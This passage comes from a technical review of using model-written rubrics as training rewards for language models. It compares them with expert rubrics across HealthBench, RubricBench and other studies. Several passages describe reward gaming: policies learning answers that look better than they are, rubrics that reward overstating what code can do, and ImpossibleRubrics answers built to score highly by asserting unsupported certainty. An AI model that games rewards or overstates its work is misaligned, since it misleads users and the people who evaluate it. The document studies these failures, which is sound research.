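Giving the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points to the direct mark, and giving it a rubric written without one added 8.1. Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric method as significantly better than the reference-based mark, but a 0.3-point difference is too small to show that either is better. The advantage was clearer when the rubric was written from a reference answer, which added 12.0 points. A developer who already has trusted answers therefore gains more by turning them into rubrics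 than by showing them to the judge.

Imitating the expert answers gave the worst result in the table. This may be because the example answers that physicians wrote for HealthBench don't score highly under the physicians' own rubrics, as Tkachenko and colleagues later found. A policy that copied those answers perfectly would still lose many points.

The choice of rubric writer mattered less than the reference answer. This comparison uses the same 1,000 test prompts:

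| Rubric writer | Reference answer? | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | yes | 35.9% |
| GPT-4o | no | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | no | 32.7% |
| Qwen 72B | no | 32.7% |
| o3-mini | no | 32.4% |
| Qwen 7B | no | 31.9% |
| Qwen 32B | no | 31.1% |

Rubrics from the six models that wrote without reference answers led to scores within 3.1 points of one another, and the smallest model's rubrics led to a higher score than those of a model more than four times its size. Even the 7-billion-parameter model's rubrics led to a score 8 points higher than the direct mark did. GPT-4o's rubrics came closest to the score reached with reference answers.

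Rubrics also helped when a weaker model was the judge, though unevenly. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, policies trained with rubrics scored 26.7%, while those trained on direct marks scored 22.0%. With the 14-billion-parameter version, the scores were 25.0% and 24.9%.

These 2025 results came from a base model that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, so almost any sensible feedback might have improved it. In 2026, Tkachenko and colleagues started from the released version of Qwen3.5-9B, which had already had this training. They trained one copy on Rubricon rubrics and another on RRD rubrics, with the same 1,204 HealthBench prompts and the same settings. Each copy then answered 500 other prompts three times, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which had also been the judge during training, scored the answers against the physicians' criteria.

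The Rubricon policy scored 0.739 and the RRD policy 0.708, a relative difference of 4.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the absolute difference is 0.021 to 0.043. The Rubricon policy scored 20.5% higher than the starting model, which puts the starting score at about 0.61. So the RRD rubrics produced about three quarters of the total gain, and Rubricon's extra steps added the rest.

Two other judges re-scored the final answers and ranked the two policies in the same order. GPT-5 mini gave them 0.675 and 0.648, and Claude Sonnet 5 gave them 0.571 and 0.536. Neither judge re-scored the starting model, so the 20.5% gain over it depends on scores from the judge that supplied the training rewards. The rubric writers also had expert help, since they saw a physician's example answer for each prompt.

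Shen and colleagues tested whether rubric training on general conversation prompts also improves answers to health questions. On the hard subset of HealthBench, they report that Qwen3-4B gained 16.0 points in following instructions, 12.5 in completeness and 5.5 in accuracy. It's encouraging that general rubrics helped in medicine at all. But completeness improved more than twice as much as accuracy, as one would expect if most rubric items reward an answer for including something.

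### Following instructions

Checklists are well suited to instruction following because instructions often state their own requirements. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, the model that writes the checklist first sees answers from four Qwen models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It lists the ways an answer could fail, turns them into yes/no questions and gives each a weight from 0 to 100. The researchers also added an item to every checklist asking whether the answer addresses the request directly and in a suitable tone. In early runs without this item, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself.

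Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote the checklists and judged the answers. It scored each answer 25 times on each checklist item, and the researchers averaged the scores. They trained on the 40% of answer pairs that differed most on at least one item. For comparison, they also picked the better answer of each pair using the same judge without a checklist, and using each of two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM.

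| Source of the preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench | IFEval | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 77.3 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 75.2 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 76.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 83.5 | 70.4 | 76.0 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Checklists | 84.1 | 75.3 | 78.6 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

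InFoBench, FollowBench and IFEval test whether a model follows explicit instructions. The FollowBench column shows how often an answer met every constraint. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to another model's. Their scores here are corrected for style and length.

Only training with checklists improved all five scores. The most informative comparison is with the plain judge, which uses the same 72-billion-parameter model without a checklist. Training with it lowered four of the five scores. Access to a stronger model doesn't explain the gains, since training the policy to imitate that model's answers lowered its InFoBench score to 73.5.

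The advantage of checklists is clearest where the test resembles a checklist. On general conversation, the Skywork reward model beat checklists by 1.9 points on Arena-Hard and 4.4 on AlpacaEval. Checklists also had mixed results on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 55.8 on FollowBench after ordinary training on example conversations and 51.7 after training with checklists.

Writing the checklist from possible failures also mattered. Training with checklists written from the instruction alone gave scores of 72.8 on FollowBench and 76.9 on IFEval, and the IFEval score was slightly below the starting model's. The judge took about four days on eight high-end processors to score the answers. Using five scores per item instead of 25 cut this time by more than half and kept much of the benefit, but the FollowBench gains became less consistent.

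Checklist scores were less accurate than either reward model at identifying the better of two answers in most categories of RewardBench, a benchmark for this task. On difficult conversations, their accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 89.9% for Skywork. A reward that is less accurate on ready-made pairs can therefore still train a better policy, so measuring accuracy on such pairs can't replace a training run.

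### Tests with exact answers

Writing longer or more impressive prose doesn't raise a model's score on a multiple-choice test. If a model trained on rubrics for open-ended questions also chooses the right option more often, it has probably improved at more than getting high scores from its judge.

Three of the six experiments provide such evidence. In one, the average score on IFEval, which uses small programs to check instructions such as a word limit or a forbidden letter, rose by just 1.3 points with checklists. Gunjal and colleagues used GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Their policy trained on science rubrics scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than the one trained on direct marks, averaged over ten runs with the options in different orders. This is good evidence that rubrics can teach a model more than how to write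 answers that satisfy a rubric, although the researchers had selected the training questions to match GPQA's subjects.

Mei and colleagues ran the broadest set of exact-answer tests. For each rubric, an agent runs up to ten searches for relevant facts, constraints and common mistakes, and a model turns this evidence into equally weighted yes/no items. The researchers first used 1,000 examples from a larger model to teach Qwen3-8B to use search tools, then trained it with GRPO on 1,000 prompts. Only the source of the rubrics differed between versions.

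| Source of the rubrics | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after the tool-use examples) | 69.9 | 39.4 | 50.8 | 73.8 | 81.8 |
| The datasets' own rubrics | 73.2 | 42.6 | 54.3 | 71.5 | 81.0 |
| GPT-5, after searching | 73.7 | 43.0 | 54.0 | 74.8 | 80.3 |
| Gemini, after searching | 71.7 | 41.5 | 57.3 | 75.0 | 83.8 |
| The policy itself, first round | 70.2 | 39.2 | 57.0 | 77.5 | 84.0 |
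| The policy itself, third round | 72.4 | 39.5 | 55.8 | 78.0 | 85.3 |

Of the five benchmarks, ResearchQA and DeepResearchBench grade written research answers. The other three are multiple-choice tests, two of which, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, cover a wide range of academic subjects. Training on GPT-5's rubrics gave the best results on the written answers but lowered the MMLU score. Training on Gemini's rubrics improved all five scores.

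Many of these differences are small compared with chance variation. The researchers used at most 400 questions per test, which gives a standard error of roughly 2.5 points at an accuracy of about 55%. The rise on GPQA from 50.8 to 57.3 is some evidence of a real improvement, but the rise to 54.0 could easily be chance. The tool-use examples had already raised Qwen3-8B from 40.0 to 50.8 on that test, and no rubric produced as large a gain afterwards.

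The starting point also matters for the claim that this method needs far less data than its rivals. On ResearchQA, all of the rubric-trained versions beat a model from *DR Tulu* (2025), which changes its rubrics during training, but the starting model already beat it by 69.9 to 67.1. The results also don't show how much GPT-5's searches contributed, because no version used rubrics that GPT-5 wrote without searching.

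Results with the policy's own rubrics suggest that a model can improve without a stronger one to write its criteria. In each round, the current policy writes new rubrics and then trains on them. The third round gave the highest scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. To find the limit, Mei and colleagues ran further rounds with a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its average score on the search-based tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 in the fourth round, and training broke down in the fifth.

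Before the scores collapsed, there was an early warning in the share of rewards at or very near 0 or 1, which rose from about 5% in the second round to nearly 20% in the third. The researchers recommend stopping when this share exceeds 15% or twice its value in the previous round, whichever is higher.

### Are human-written rubrics better rewards?

Model-written rubrics are a worthwhile saving only if experts' rubrics don't train much better policies. In the most direct comparison, by Gunjal and colleagues, a policy trained on model-written rubrics with reference answers scored 35.9%, while one trained on human-written rubrics scored 34.8%. The human rubrics should have had an advantage, since they came from the same benchmark as the rubrics used in the test.

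The 1.1-point gap between human and model rubrics is best read as a tie. In another table, the researchers report 37.2% for what appears to be the same set-up with o3-mini and reference answers, which differs from their other figure by 1.3 points, more than the gap itself. The same table suggests that the details of rubric design mattered little in these runs. Removing the importance labels gave 38.8%, removing the pitfall items changed nothing, and only cutting the rubric down to its Essential items lowered the score, to 34.9%.

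The tie also depends on the reference answers. Without them, model-written rubrics led to 32.0%, 2.8 points less than human-written ones. So matching the human-written rubrics in this experiment still required experts to write answers, though not rubrics.

Mei and colleagues found that training on GPT-5's rubrics gave slightly better results on both research benchmarks than training on the datasets' own rubrics. They describe the datasets' rubrics as expert-authored, but the comparison was largely between different models' rubrics. Only 200 of the 1,000 training prompts came from HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote. Another 400 came from the two datasets by Gunjal and colleagues, whose rubrics GPT-4o and o3-mini had written.

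Some developers still pay experts to write rubrics. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, argue that models tend to miss what a user really wants. Their example is someone who asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarizing an economics article in Spanish. A rubric based on the literal request would reward lists of beginner vocabulary. Experts wrote rubrics of 10 to 40 items for 1,000 training prompts. They tested each item by editing a sample answer so that the correct verdict changed, then confirming that the judge's verdict changed too.

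After training on these rubrics, a 4-billion-parameter model met 15.5 percentage points more of the criteria on held-out prompts. It also gained 8.4 points on AdvancedIF and 10.1 on MultiChallenge, two benchmarks built by other researchers. These are large gains from 1,000 prompts. But they don't show which kind of rubric is better, because the policy, prompts and tests all differ from those in the experiments with model-written rubrics. Outside medicine, finding out would require a training run that changes only who writes the rubric.

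### What human experts preferred

Goel and colleagues ran the only one of the six experiments in which people judged the final answers. The task was to write a research plan. Llama 4 Maverick read published machine-learning papers and wrote a research goal, a rubric and a sample solution for each. Claude 4 Sonnet then cut the rubric from 15 items to 10 and selected the best example from each paper.

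One goal is to design a system that improves the documentation of software tools for language models. Half of its rubric repeats requirements in the goal, such as full automation. The other half covers features of the paper's method that the goal doesn't mention, such as a rule for when to stop revising the documentation.

The judge was a frozen copy of the policy from before training, but it had the rubric and the sample solution, while the policy saw only the goal. Checking a plan with that material is easier than writing one without it. For each rubric item, the judge also listed any violations of seven general guidelines against problems such as vagueness, overlooked flaws and unnecessary cost, and the item earned credit only if there were none. The policy lost reward if its plan exceeded 750 words, because early versions had produced much longer plans.

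For the final test, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained and original models for 100 goals. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes for each judgment. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, with a margin of error of about 5 points. When all three agreed, they chose the trained model's plan 31 times and the original model's twice. The trained model's plans scored an average of 7.9 out of ten, up from 7.3 for the original model's.

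In the separate ratings, experts favoured the trained model for meeting the requirements (77.1%), soundness (72.5%) and likely research outcomes (73.4%). But they judged its plan clearer to carry out only 43.7% of the time, and more feasible only 36.4% of the time. Training had made the plans more thorough and more complicated. Although the length limit held down the word count, it did not limit how many steps a researcher would have to perform.

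The experts also rated 84% of the rubric items as at least necessary for a good plan, and gave the items an average score of 4.3 out of 5. These ratings only measure whether the listed items belong in the rubric, so an incomplete rubric could score just as well.

The 70% preference is the best evidence that training on model-written criteria can produce answers that people find better. The experts compared the trained model only with its starting point, so the result doesn't show that rubrics beat other rewards. The rubrics also weren't the only source of improvement. In tests with a smaller policy, Qwen3-4B, Claude 4 Sonnet judged that the model trained with the full method met 29.7% of the items, up from 12.0% before training. The figure was 20.9% without the paper-specific rubrics and 19.8% without the seven guidelines, which the researchers had compiled from known weaknesses of model-written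 research ideas. The guidelines therefore contributed about as much as the rubrics did.

For other fields, Goel and colleagues used three stronger models as judges. They report relative gains of 12–22% across machine learning, medicine and new preprints. A policy trained only on medical papers improved by 15% on machine-learning goals, so it had learned something general about research plans. But when the three models compared plans using the experts' instructions, their majority verdict agreed only modestly with the experts' (Cohen's kappa was 0.297, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The gains in medicine are therefore much less certain than the machine-learning experts' own preference.

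## How well do model-written rubrics agree with expert judgment?

Model-written rubrics agree only partly with expert-written ones. Researchers can compare the items in the two rubrics, which of two answers scores higher under each rubric, or how each rubric ranks a larger set of answers. A model-written rubric can closely match the expert one on one of these comparisons and match it poorly on another.

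Suppose a physician had written a four-item rubric for the bicarbonate question, covering the formula, the dose, a warning about overcorrection, and advice to repeat the blood tests before giving more. The model's seven-item rubric contains three of these items, so its recall is 75%. Its other four items match nothing in the physician's rubric, so its unmatched rate is 57%. The two rubrics might still favour the same answers, because an answer that gets the dose right probably does well on the other items too. Two rubrics with the same items could also favour different answers if their weights differed.

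Researchers usually measure agreement on choices by accuracy, the share of pairs in which the rubric leads a judge to the answer that people preferred. For rankings, they score several answers with both the model's rubric and an expert's, then correlate the scores. *FinAutoRubric* (2026), which concerns systems for financial research, uses Kendall's tau-b. This measure compares the number of answer pairs that the two rubrics put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders, and adjusts for ties. The paper also reports the average difference between the two rubrics' scores, since a rubric can order answers correctly while scoring all of them too high. Scoring every answer too high by the same amount matters for a benchmark but not for training with GRPO, which cancels constant shifts.

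### Matching the items

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written rubrics with rubrics from five published methods. Most of the human rubrics have four to six yes/no items. A language model then looked for matches between the human rubrics and the others, counting two items as a match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same answers.

| Method | Average number of items | Human items recovered | Own items that match no human item |
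|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| OpenRubrics | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |

CheckEval, the best method, still missed nearly half of the human items. It probably did best because it starts from general criteria that people selected.

Zhang and colleagues call the last column the "hallucination rate". The term overstates the problem, because an item can be valid without appearing in the human rubric. The annotators were told to list essential conditions and not to be exhaustive, and a senior reviewer then removed anything that seemed subjective or non-essential. If a model wrote a 15-item rubric containing all five items of a human one and ten other sensible items, its "hallucination rate" would be 67%, close to the figures for the three longest rubrics in the table.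 Length doesn't explain the rates for the short rubrics, however. RocketEval writes about as many items as the annotators did, and more than half of its items match nothing in the human rubric.

A second measurement in the same study better estimates how many items are useless. Claude 4.5 Haiku rated how necessary each item was to the user's request, from 1 to 5. It gave the lowest rating, for irrelevant or invented requirements, to 17.9% of the model-written items and 10.1% of the human-written ones. By this measure, the share of useless items is higher for models than for people, but far below 54–76%.

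Any figure for matching items also depends on how strict the matching is. Dhole had a small model rate the similarity of each pair of items from 0 to 9, kept the best match for each item in both rubrics, and combined these ratings into one score between 0 and 1. On 300 HealthBench conversations, rubrics written from the prompt alone scored 0.52. Adding 20 randomly chosen expert rubrics as examples raised the score to 0.55, and adding rubrics from similar conversations raised it to 0.57. A model that Dhole trained to imitate the physicians' rubrics scored only 0.48, although its rubrics shared more wording with the physicians' than the prompt-only rubrics did. It had apparently learned the physicians' phrasing better than their choice of criteria.

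Dhole also found that 55.7% of the prompt-only items matched nothing in the physicians' rubrics when the similarity threshold was 0.2, compared with 8.7% when it was 0.1. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, saw a similar effect with newer models on 105 HealthBench prompts. The combined score was about 0.5 with Dhole's similarity ratings, but fell as low as 0.1 when a match required one item to logically imply the other.

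People who match items by hand can find more overlap. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, compared 158 checklist items written by GPT-4o with 116 written by people for instructions from InFoBench. They found a human counterpart for 104 of the model-written items and a model-written counterpart for 67 of the human ones. These instructions state most of their requirements, so less has to be inferred. The unmatched model-written items often covered something important that the instruction left unstated, and the unmatched human items tended to check the format.

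None of these percentages has a human baseline. Two annotators independently drafted each rubric in RubricBench before the senior reviewer merged the drafts, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the drafts overlapped. A model that recovers 54% of the items is doing well if two people typically share 60% of theirs, but badly if they share 90%.

### Choosing between two answers

RubricBench also tests whether a rubric helps a judge pick the better of two answers. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers from existing collections of human preferences, mostly about general conversation, programming and science. Each judge compared the answers without a rubric, with a rubric it wrote from the prompt, and with the human-written rubric. Choosing at random would be correct 50% of the time.

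| Judge | No rubric | Self-written rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

DeepSeek-v3.2 improved a great deal when it wrote its own rubric, but the three judges that did best without a rubric gained only about 2 or 3 points from writing one. All the judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with their own. This gap is widest on safety prompts, where the human rubric often requires a refusal.

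The judges' ability to apply a rubric explains little of this gap. Two people with experience in evaluating language models judged 100 of the pairs, and they chose correctly 92% of the time with the human rubrics but only 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. On the same pairs, Gemini chose correctly 83% of the time with the human rubrics and 54% with its own, so the people did worse with Gemini's rubrics than Gemini did with the human ones.

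More computation didn't close the gap either. When GPT-4o-mini used 32 sampled rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, while Gemini 3 Flash's stayed around 57%. Repeated refinement of the rubrics changed accuracy by about a point at most. With just two items drawn at random from each human rubric, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4%, and with eight it reached 85.3%. The models seem to rarely generate the missing items, even in many attempts.

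Zhang and colleagues deliberately collected difficult pairs, so these figures don't describe ordinary prompts. A pair qualified if the instruction was complex, with several stated or unstated requirements; if the worse answer looked better, for example because it was at least 1.5 times as long, had neater formatting or sounded more confident; or if judge models could make at least two errors of reasoning when comparing the answers. A capable judge can score 38.8%, well below chance, because it chooses the more impressive answer, which is worse in many of these pairs. Choosing pairs that models judge badly also biases the comparison, because it lowers the scores of models working alone but not necessarily those of models with human help. On Shen and colleagues' less selective set of human preferences, GPT-4o was right about two thirds of the time without a rubric.

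Still, difficult pairs may be a reasonable preview of late training. A policy that has learned to earn rubric points will produce more answers that look better than they are, and the choice of rubric matters most here for such answers.

A more elaborate way of writing rubrics doesn't clearly do better on this benchmark. Tkachenko and colleagues report that Rubricon rubrics picked the preferred answer 59.8% of the time, compared with 59.3% for a coding agent that was free to choose its own procedure and 57.5% for OpenRubrics. But they counted a comparison only when the two answers' scores differed by more than 0.10, which left 1,760 of 3,441 comparisons for Rubricon and 2,133 for OpenRubrics. If each method were right on half of its excluded comparisons, Rubricon's lead over OpenRubrics would shrink from 2.3 points to 0.4 (55.0% compared with 54.6%).

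### Ranking several answers

A pair gives only one bit of information, so Tkachenko and colleagues also had eight newer models answer each prompt. A judge scored all eight answers with the model-written rubric and again with the expert one, and the researchers compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. If there are *n* answers without ties, and *d* is the difference between an answer's places in the two rankings, this is

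ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The correlation equals 1 when the rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The next table shows the average correlation for each method. ProfBench covers finance, consulting and physics, ACE covers consumer questions such as shopping and home repairs, and PRBench covers finance and law.

| Method | ProfBench | ACE | PRBench | HealthBench |
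|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRubrics, prompt only | 0.202 | 0.276 | 0.071 | 0.119 |
| QSRG, prompt only | 0.361 | 0.225 | 0.226 | 0.172 |
| QSRG, with added material | 0.267 | 0.301 | 0.353 | 0.279 |
| Coding agent | 0.283 | 0.333 | 0.363 | 0.294 |
| RRD | 0.394 | 0.316 | 0.497 | 0.365 |
| Rubricon | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.516 | 0.388 |

Rubricon had the highest correlation on all four benchmarks, averaging 0.428. For example, if the eight answers are numbered 1 to 8 in the expert rubric's order, a rubric that put them in the order 2, 4, 5, 7, 1, 3, 8, 6 would have a correlation of 0.43. It would order 19 of the 28 pairs the same way as the expert rubric, but would put the expert rubric's top answer fifth.

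The material that the rubric writer receives matters here too. QSRG, a trained rubric writer, did much better on PRBench and HealthBench when it also saw sample answers and expert material, which included an expert's step-by-step reasoning for PRBench and a physician's example answer for HealthBench. On ProfBench, where the added material was only sample answers, its correlation fell, but the benchmark has just 28 tasks, so the difference could be chance. The very low figures for OpenRubrics also reflect its smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters, whereas GPT-5.1 wrote the rubrics for Rubricon and RRD.

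These correlations depend on which answers are in the set. All eight came from capable models, and answers of similar quality are hard to rank. Adding a few very poor answers would probably raise every correlation in the table, even though the rubrics would be no better. Skalnes and colleagues found that the correlation changed when they used a different set of models to write the answers, though the ranking of the rubric writers stayed fairly stable.

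Dhole reports higher correlations on HealthBench, 0.43 for prompt-only rubrics and 0.55 with retrieved examples. Each prompt had only one answer, written by a physician, so these correlations are across prompts and measure whether both rubrics gave high scores to the same physicians' answers. GRPO instead compares several answers to the same prompt, so the correlations from Tkachenko and colleagues are more relevant to training.

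### Are expert rubrics a sound standard?

All these comparisons treat the human rubric as correct, but Tkachenko and colleagues did not trust every expert rubric. They read samples from many datasets and rejected most of the datasets. They also left out the chemistry tasks in ProfBench because criteria were vague or demanded inconsistent numerical precision, and for three of the four benchmarks they kept only rubrics with at least ten items. Their results therefore describe agreement with the expert rubrics they trusted most.

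The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench also fit poorly with how physicians answer. In Dhole's tests, the physicians' own example answers earned only about 37% of the points. Skalnes and colleagues compared each of these answers with a deliberately bad one, which a language model wrote to satisfy the rubric for a different conversation. The physician's answer scored higher only about 60% of the time. The bad answers were not always very bad, since they still met about three-quarters of the criteria that the same model normally met. Even so, rubrics that barely favor a physician's reply over a misdirected one are a weak standard. One likely reason is that the physicians wrote short replies, while their rubrics list everything that a thorough reply could include.

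The "experts" in these studies also aren't always specialists in the topic. *ResearchRubrics* used rubric writers with a strong background in science or engineering, who chose topics they knew but weren't specialists in each one. RubricBench used nine annotators, who were practitioners and doctoral students. Their rubrics clearly work better than the models' on that benchmark's pairs, so the advantage may come more from working out what the user needs than from specialist knowledge.

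People also disagree about whether an answer meets a given rubric item. Tkachenko and colleagues re-marked 367 verdicts from ProfBench as non-experts and agreed with the experts on 64.0% of them, while GPT-5 mini agreed on 72.5%.

Furuhashi and colleagues give a reason to doubt human marks as well as human rubrics. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, mark answers using a full checklist, then removed one item at a time. They classed an item as unhelpful if removing it brought the mark closer to the average human mark. They examined 102 unhelpful items that GPT-4o had written for InFoBench, and 75 of them had a counterpart in the human-written checklists. So people had often thought it worth checking the same things that seemed to lower agreement with human marks. The small judge may have misapplied some of these items, but the human marks were also noisy, with a correlation between raters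 of 0.35 on the easier instructions and 0.52 on the harder ones.

Expert-written criteria can become harder to apply as intended when a model rewrites them. *ResearchRubrics* had a language model expand each expert criterion with qualifications and examples, then measured how well judges' verdicts matched those of nine human annotators. It used the macro F1 score, which gives "met" and "not met" verdicts equal weight so that the more common one doesn't dominate. The score fell from 0.72–0.76 with the original criteria to 0.51–0.56 with the expanded ones. The researchers suggest that the longer versions drifted from the original meaning. Short examples inside the criteria, by contrast, raised the score by 0.01 to 0.03.

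### Why rubrics that disagree can train similar policies

The gap of 22 to 28 points in RubricBench seems inconsistent with the training runs of Gunjal and colleagues, where human-written and model-written rubrics nearly tied. The results differ partly because Gunjal and colleagues' best rubric writer saw a reference answer, while the judges in RubricBench wrote their rubrics from the prompt alone. But reference answers can't fully explain the difference, because even without them, model-written rubrics produced about three quarters of the gain over direct marks that human rubrics did.

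Training also needs much less from a rubric than RubricBench does. A judge in RubricBench has to get each difficult pair right, whereas a policy learns from thousands of groups of ordinary answers, and errors that differ from prompt to prompt tend to cancel. A simplified calculation shows how much agreement is enough. Suppose that an update changes the probability of each of *n* sampled answers in proportion to its advantage *A*, and that *e* is the answer's score under the expert rubric. The average expert score then changes in proportion to

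(A₁e₁ + A₂e₂ + … + Aₙeₙ) / n = rσ

where σ is the standard deviation of the expert scores in the group and *r* is the ordinary correlation between the two rubrics' scores. If the reward came from the expert rubric itself, *r* would be 1. A model-written rubric with a correlation of 0.4 would therefore still improve the expert score, but at 40% of the speed. That is compatible with many wrong choices between individual answers. The calculation fails if the rubrics make the same mistake on most prompts, such as always rewarding length, because those errors add up instead of cancelling.

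This formula depends on the correlation across several answers by one policy. The studies above don't measure it, because their answers came from different models, and a stronger model tends to do better under any reasonable rubric. Skalnes and colleagues therefore tested agreement by having GPT-5.6-Terra edit its own answers, as lightly as possible, until each met every item of a model-written rubric. Then they counted how many of the physicians' criteria each original answer had failed and its edited version met.

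The edits barely helped. With rubrics from Claude Opus 5, the answers gained 11% of the physicians' criteria they had failed. With rubrics from Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the gain was not distinguishable from zero. Edits in the other direction had a large effect. When the model changed an answer to fail every model-written item, the answer lost 55–70% of the physicians' criteria it had met. The pattern was similar when the edits targeted one item at a time. Correcting a failed model-written item left the physicians' verdicts unchanged in 82–87% of cases, while making the answer fail an item it had met left them unchanged in 47–57%.

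Some of this asymmetry comes from the size of the edits. Editing an answer to fail every item cut it to 42% of its original length on average, and an answer missing more than half its text will do badly under almost any rubric. But the items an answer failed before editing also resembled the physicians' criteria less than the items it met. Model and expert rubrics seem to share the basic requirements, which a strong model's answer already meets, but to differ on what would make a good answer better.

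This could explain why the two kinds of rubric trained almost equally good policies. Gunjal and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter base model, which must have missed many of the basic requirements, so training on either kind of rubric could improve it. If that is right, human rubrics should have a larger advantage when the policy is already strong. The evidence for this is indirect, because Skalnes and colleagues edited finished answers rather than training a policy. Tkachenko and colleagues provide some evidence against it. Their policy had already learned to act as an assistant, and training on Rubricon rubrics still raised its score under the physicians' criteria. They also trained on the physicians' own rubrics while choosing training settings but don't report those scores, so it isn't clear how much of the possible gain the Rubricon policy missed.

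## Which qualities do model-written rubrics leave out?

Model-written rubrics tend to leave out conditions that the prompt doesn't state. The rubrics may not check whether the request can be met, whether the user has given enough information, or whether a model should refuse. They also contain few items about errors and can lack facts that only a specialist would know. Most of the evidence comes from individual cases and from benchmarks that researchers built to expose these gaps, so it shows that the omissions happen but gives little indication of how common they are in rubrics for ordinary training prompts.

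### Whether the task can be done

In one RubricBench prompt, the user wants generic Java code that converts SQL database queries to the format of MongoDB, a different kind of database, and handles every case. The human-written rubric requires an answer to say that covering every case is unrealistic, define which queries it supports, and write code for those. The model-written rubric requires full coverage, as well as particular software libraries and a particular programming pattern that the user didn't mention.

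Zhang and colleagues compared two answers to this prompt, a partial converter that claimed to handle everything and an answer that admitted the limits and offered code for a subset. The honest answer did better under the human rubric but worse under the model-written one. Training on the model-written rubric would therefore reward a policy for overstating what its code can do.

A faulty premise in a question can also carry over into the rubric with milder results. The boric acid question asks for examples of how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, and the rubric has an item for explaining this, worth 13% of the total under the category weights that Gunjal and colleagues used. An answer that only points out that the word isn't a chemical term would fail the item, while one that invents a substance of that name could pass. The damage is limited because an answer could also pass by quietly reading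 the word as "emulsifiers".

The question also wrongly brings in solubility products, which describe how salts dissolve. Boric acid isn't a salt, and one pitfall item in the same rubric penalizes answers that assume solubility products determine its solubility. The rubric writer could therefore challenge a premise that conflicted with its knowledge of chemistry, but it accepted a word it should not have recognised.

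*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) tested this weakness with 169 tasks. Each consists of a few documents and a question that calls for a conclusion the documents can't support. For instance, the documents may contradict each other or refute the question's premise. The rubric writer gets the question and the documents but no hint that anything is wrong. Claude Opus 5 then writes an answer designed to score as high as possible under the rubric, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scores it alongside an honest answer prepared in advance. The rubric fails if the designed answer scores at least as high as the honest one and a checking model finds that the designed answer violates the task's list of permitted and prohibited claims.

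One question asks for a single probability, without hedging, that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents report no trials on preventing infection, and the evidence they report about hospital patients is very uncertain. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave 15 points for a percentage to one decimal place, 15 for expressing no uncertainty, and 20 for stating the preventive effect as 0.0% on the grounds that no trials exist. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, that the documents provide no such probability, scored 36.

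Rubrics from eleven models failed on 8–26% of the 150 tasks in the main test. These rates depend heavily on the checking model. On 45 of the harder tasks, the researchers changed only the checker and kept the rubrics, answers and scores the same. The failure rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol. Rubrics based on the lists of permitted and prohibited claims never failed on these tasks, so a rubric can handle such questions if its writer recognises the problem.

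Whether a model recognises the missing condition is partly chance. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 tasks, and on 27 tasks some of the six failed and others didn't. A second draft would therefore sometimes include the condition, although sampling more rubrics didn't improve results on RubricBench.

### Whether to ask for missing information

Another RubricBench user writes "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gives no interest rate. If the user means a single deposit with interest compounded yearly, it would grow to about 291,000 at 3% or 689,000 at 6%. The human rubric requires an answer to say what is missing, ask for it, and avoid calculating with guessed figures. The model-written rubric only requires the arithmetic to be right under the answer's own assumptions. Under that rubric, an answer that asked for the rate failed and one that assumed 3% passed.

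The human rubric is debatable here. Its ban on guessed figures would penalize a response that gives an example at a stated rate and then asks for the real one, which many users would probably prefer. But the model-written rubric still has a gap, because it gives no credit for noticing that the rate is missing.

A clarifying question will usually score poorly on a rubric that lists content, because it is short and contains little of what the list requires. Tkachenko and colleagues' rule against demanding invented figures would remove some harmful items, but the rubric would still need an item that rewards asking for clarification.

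### Safety limits and refusal

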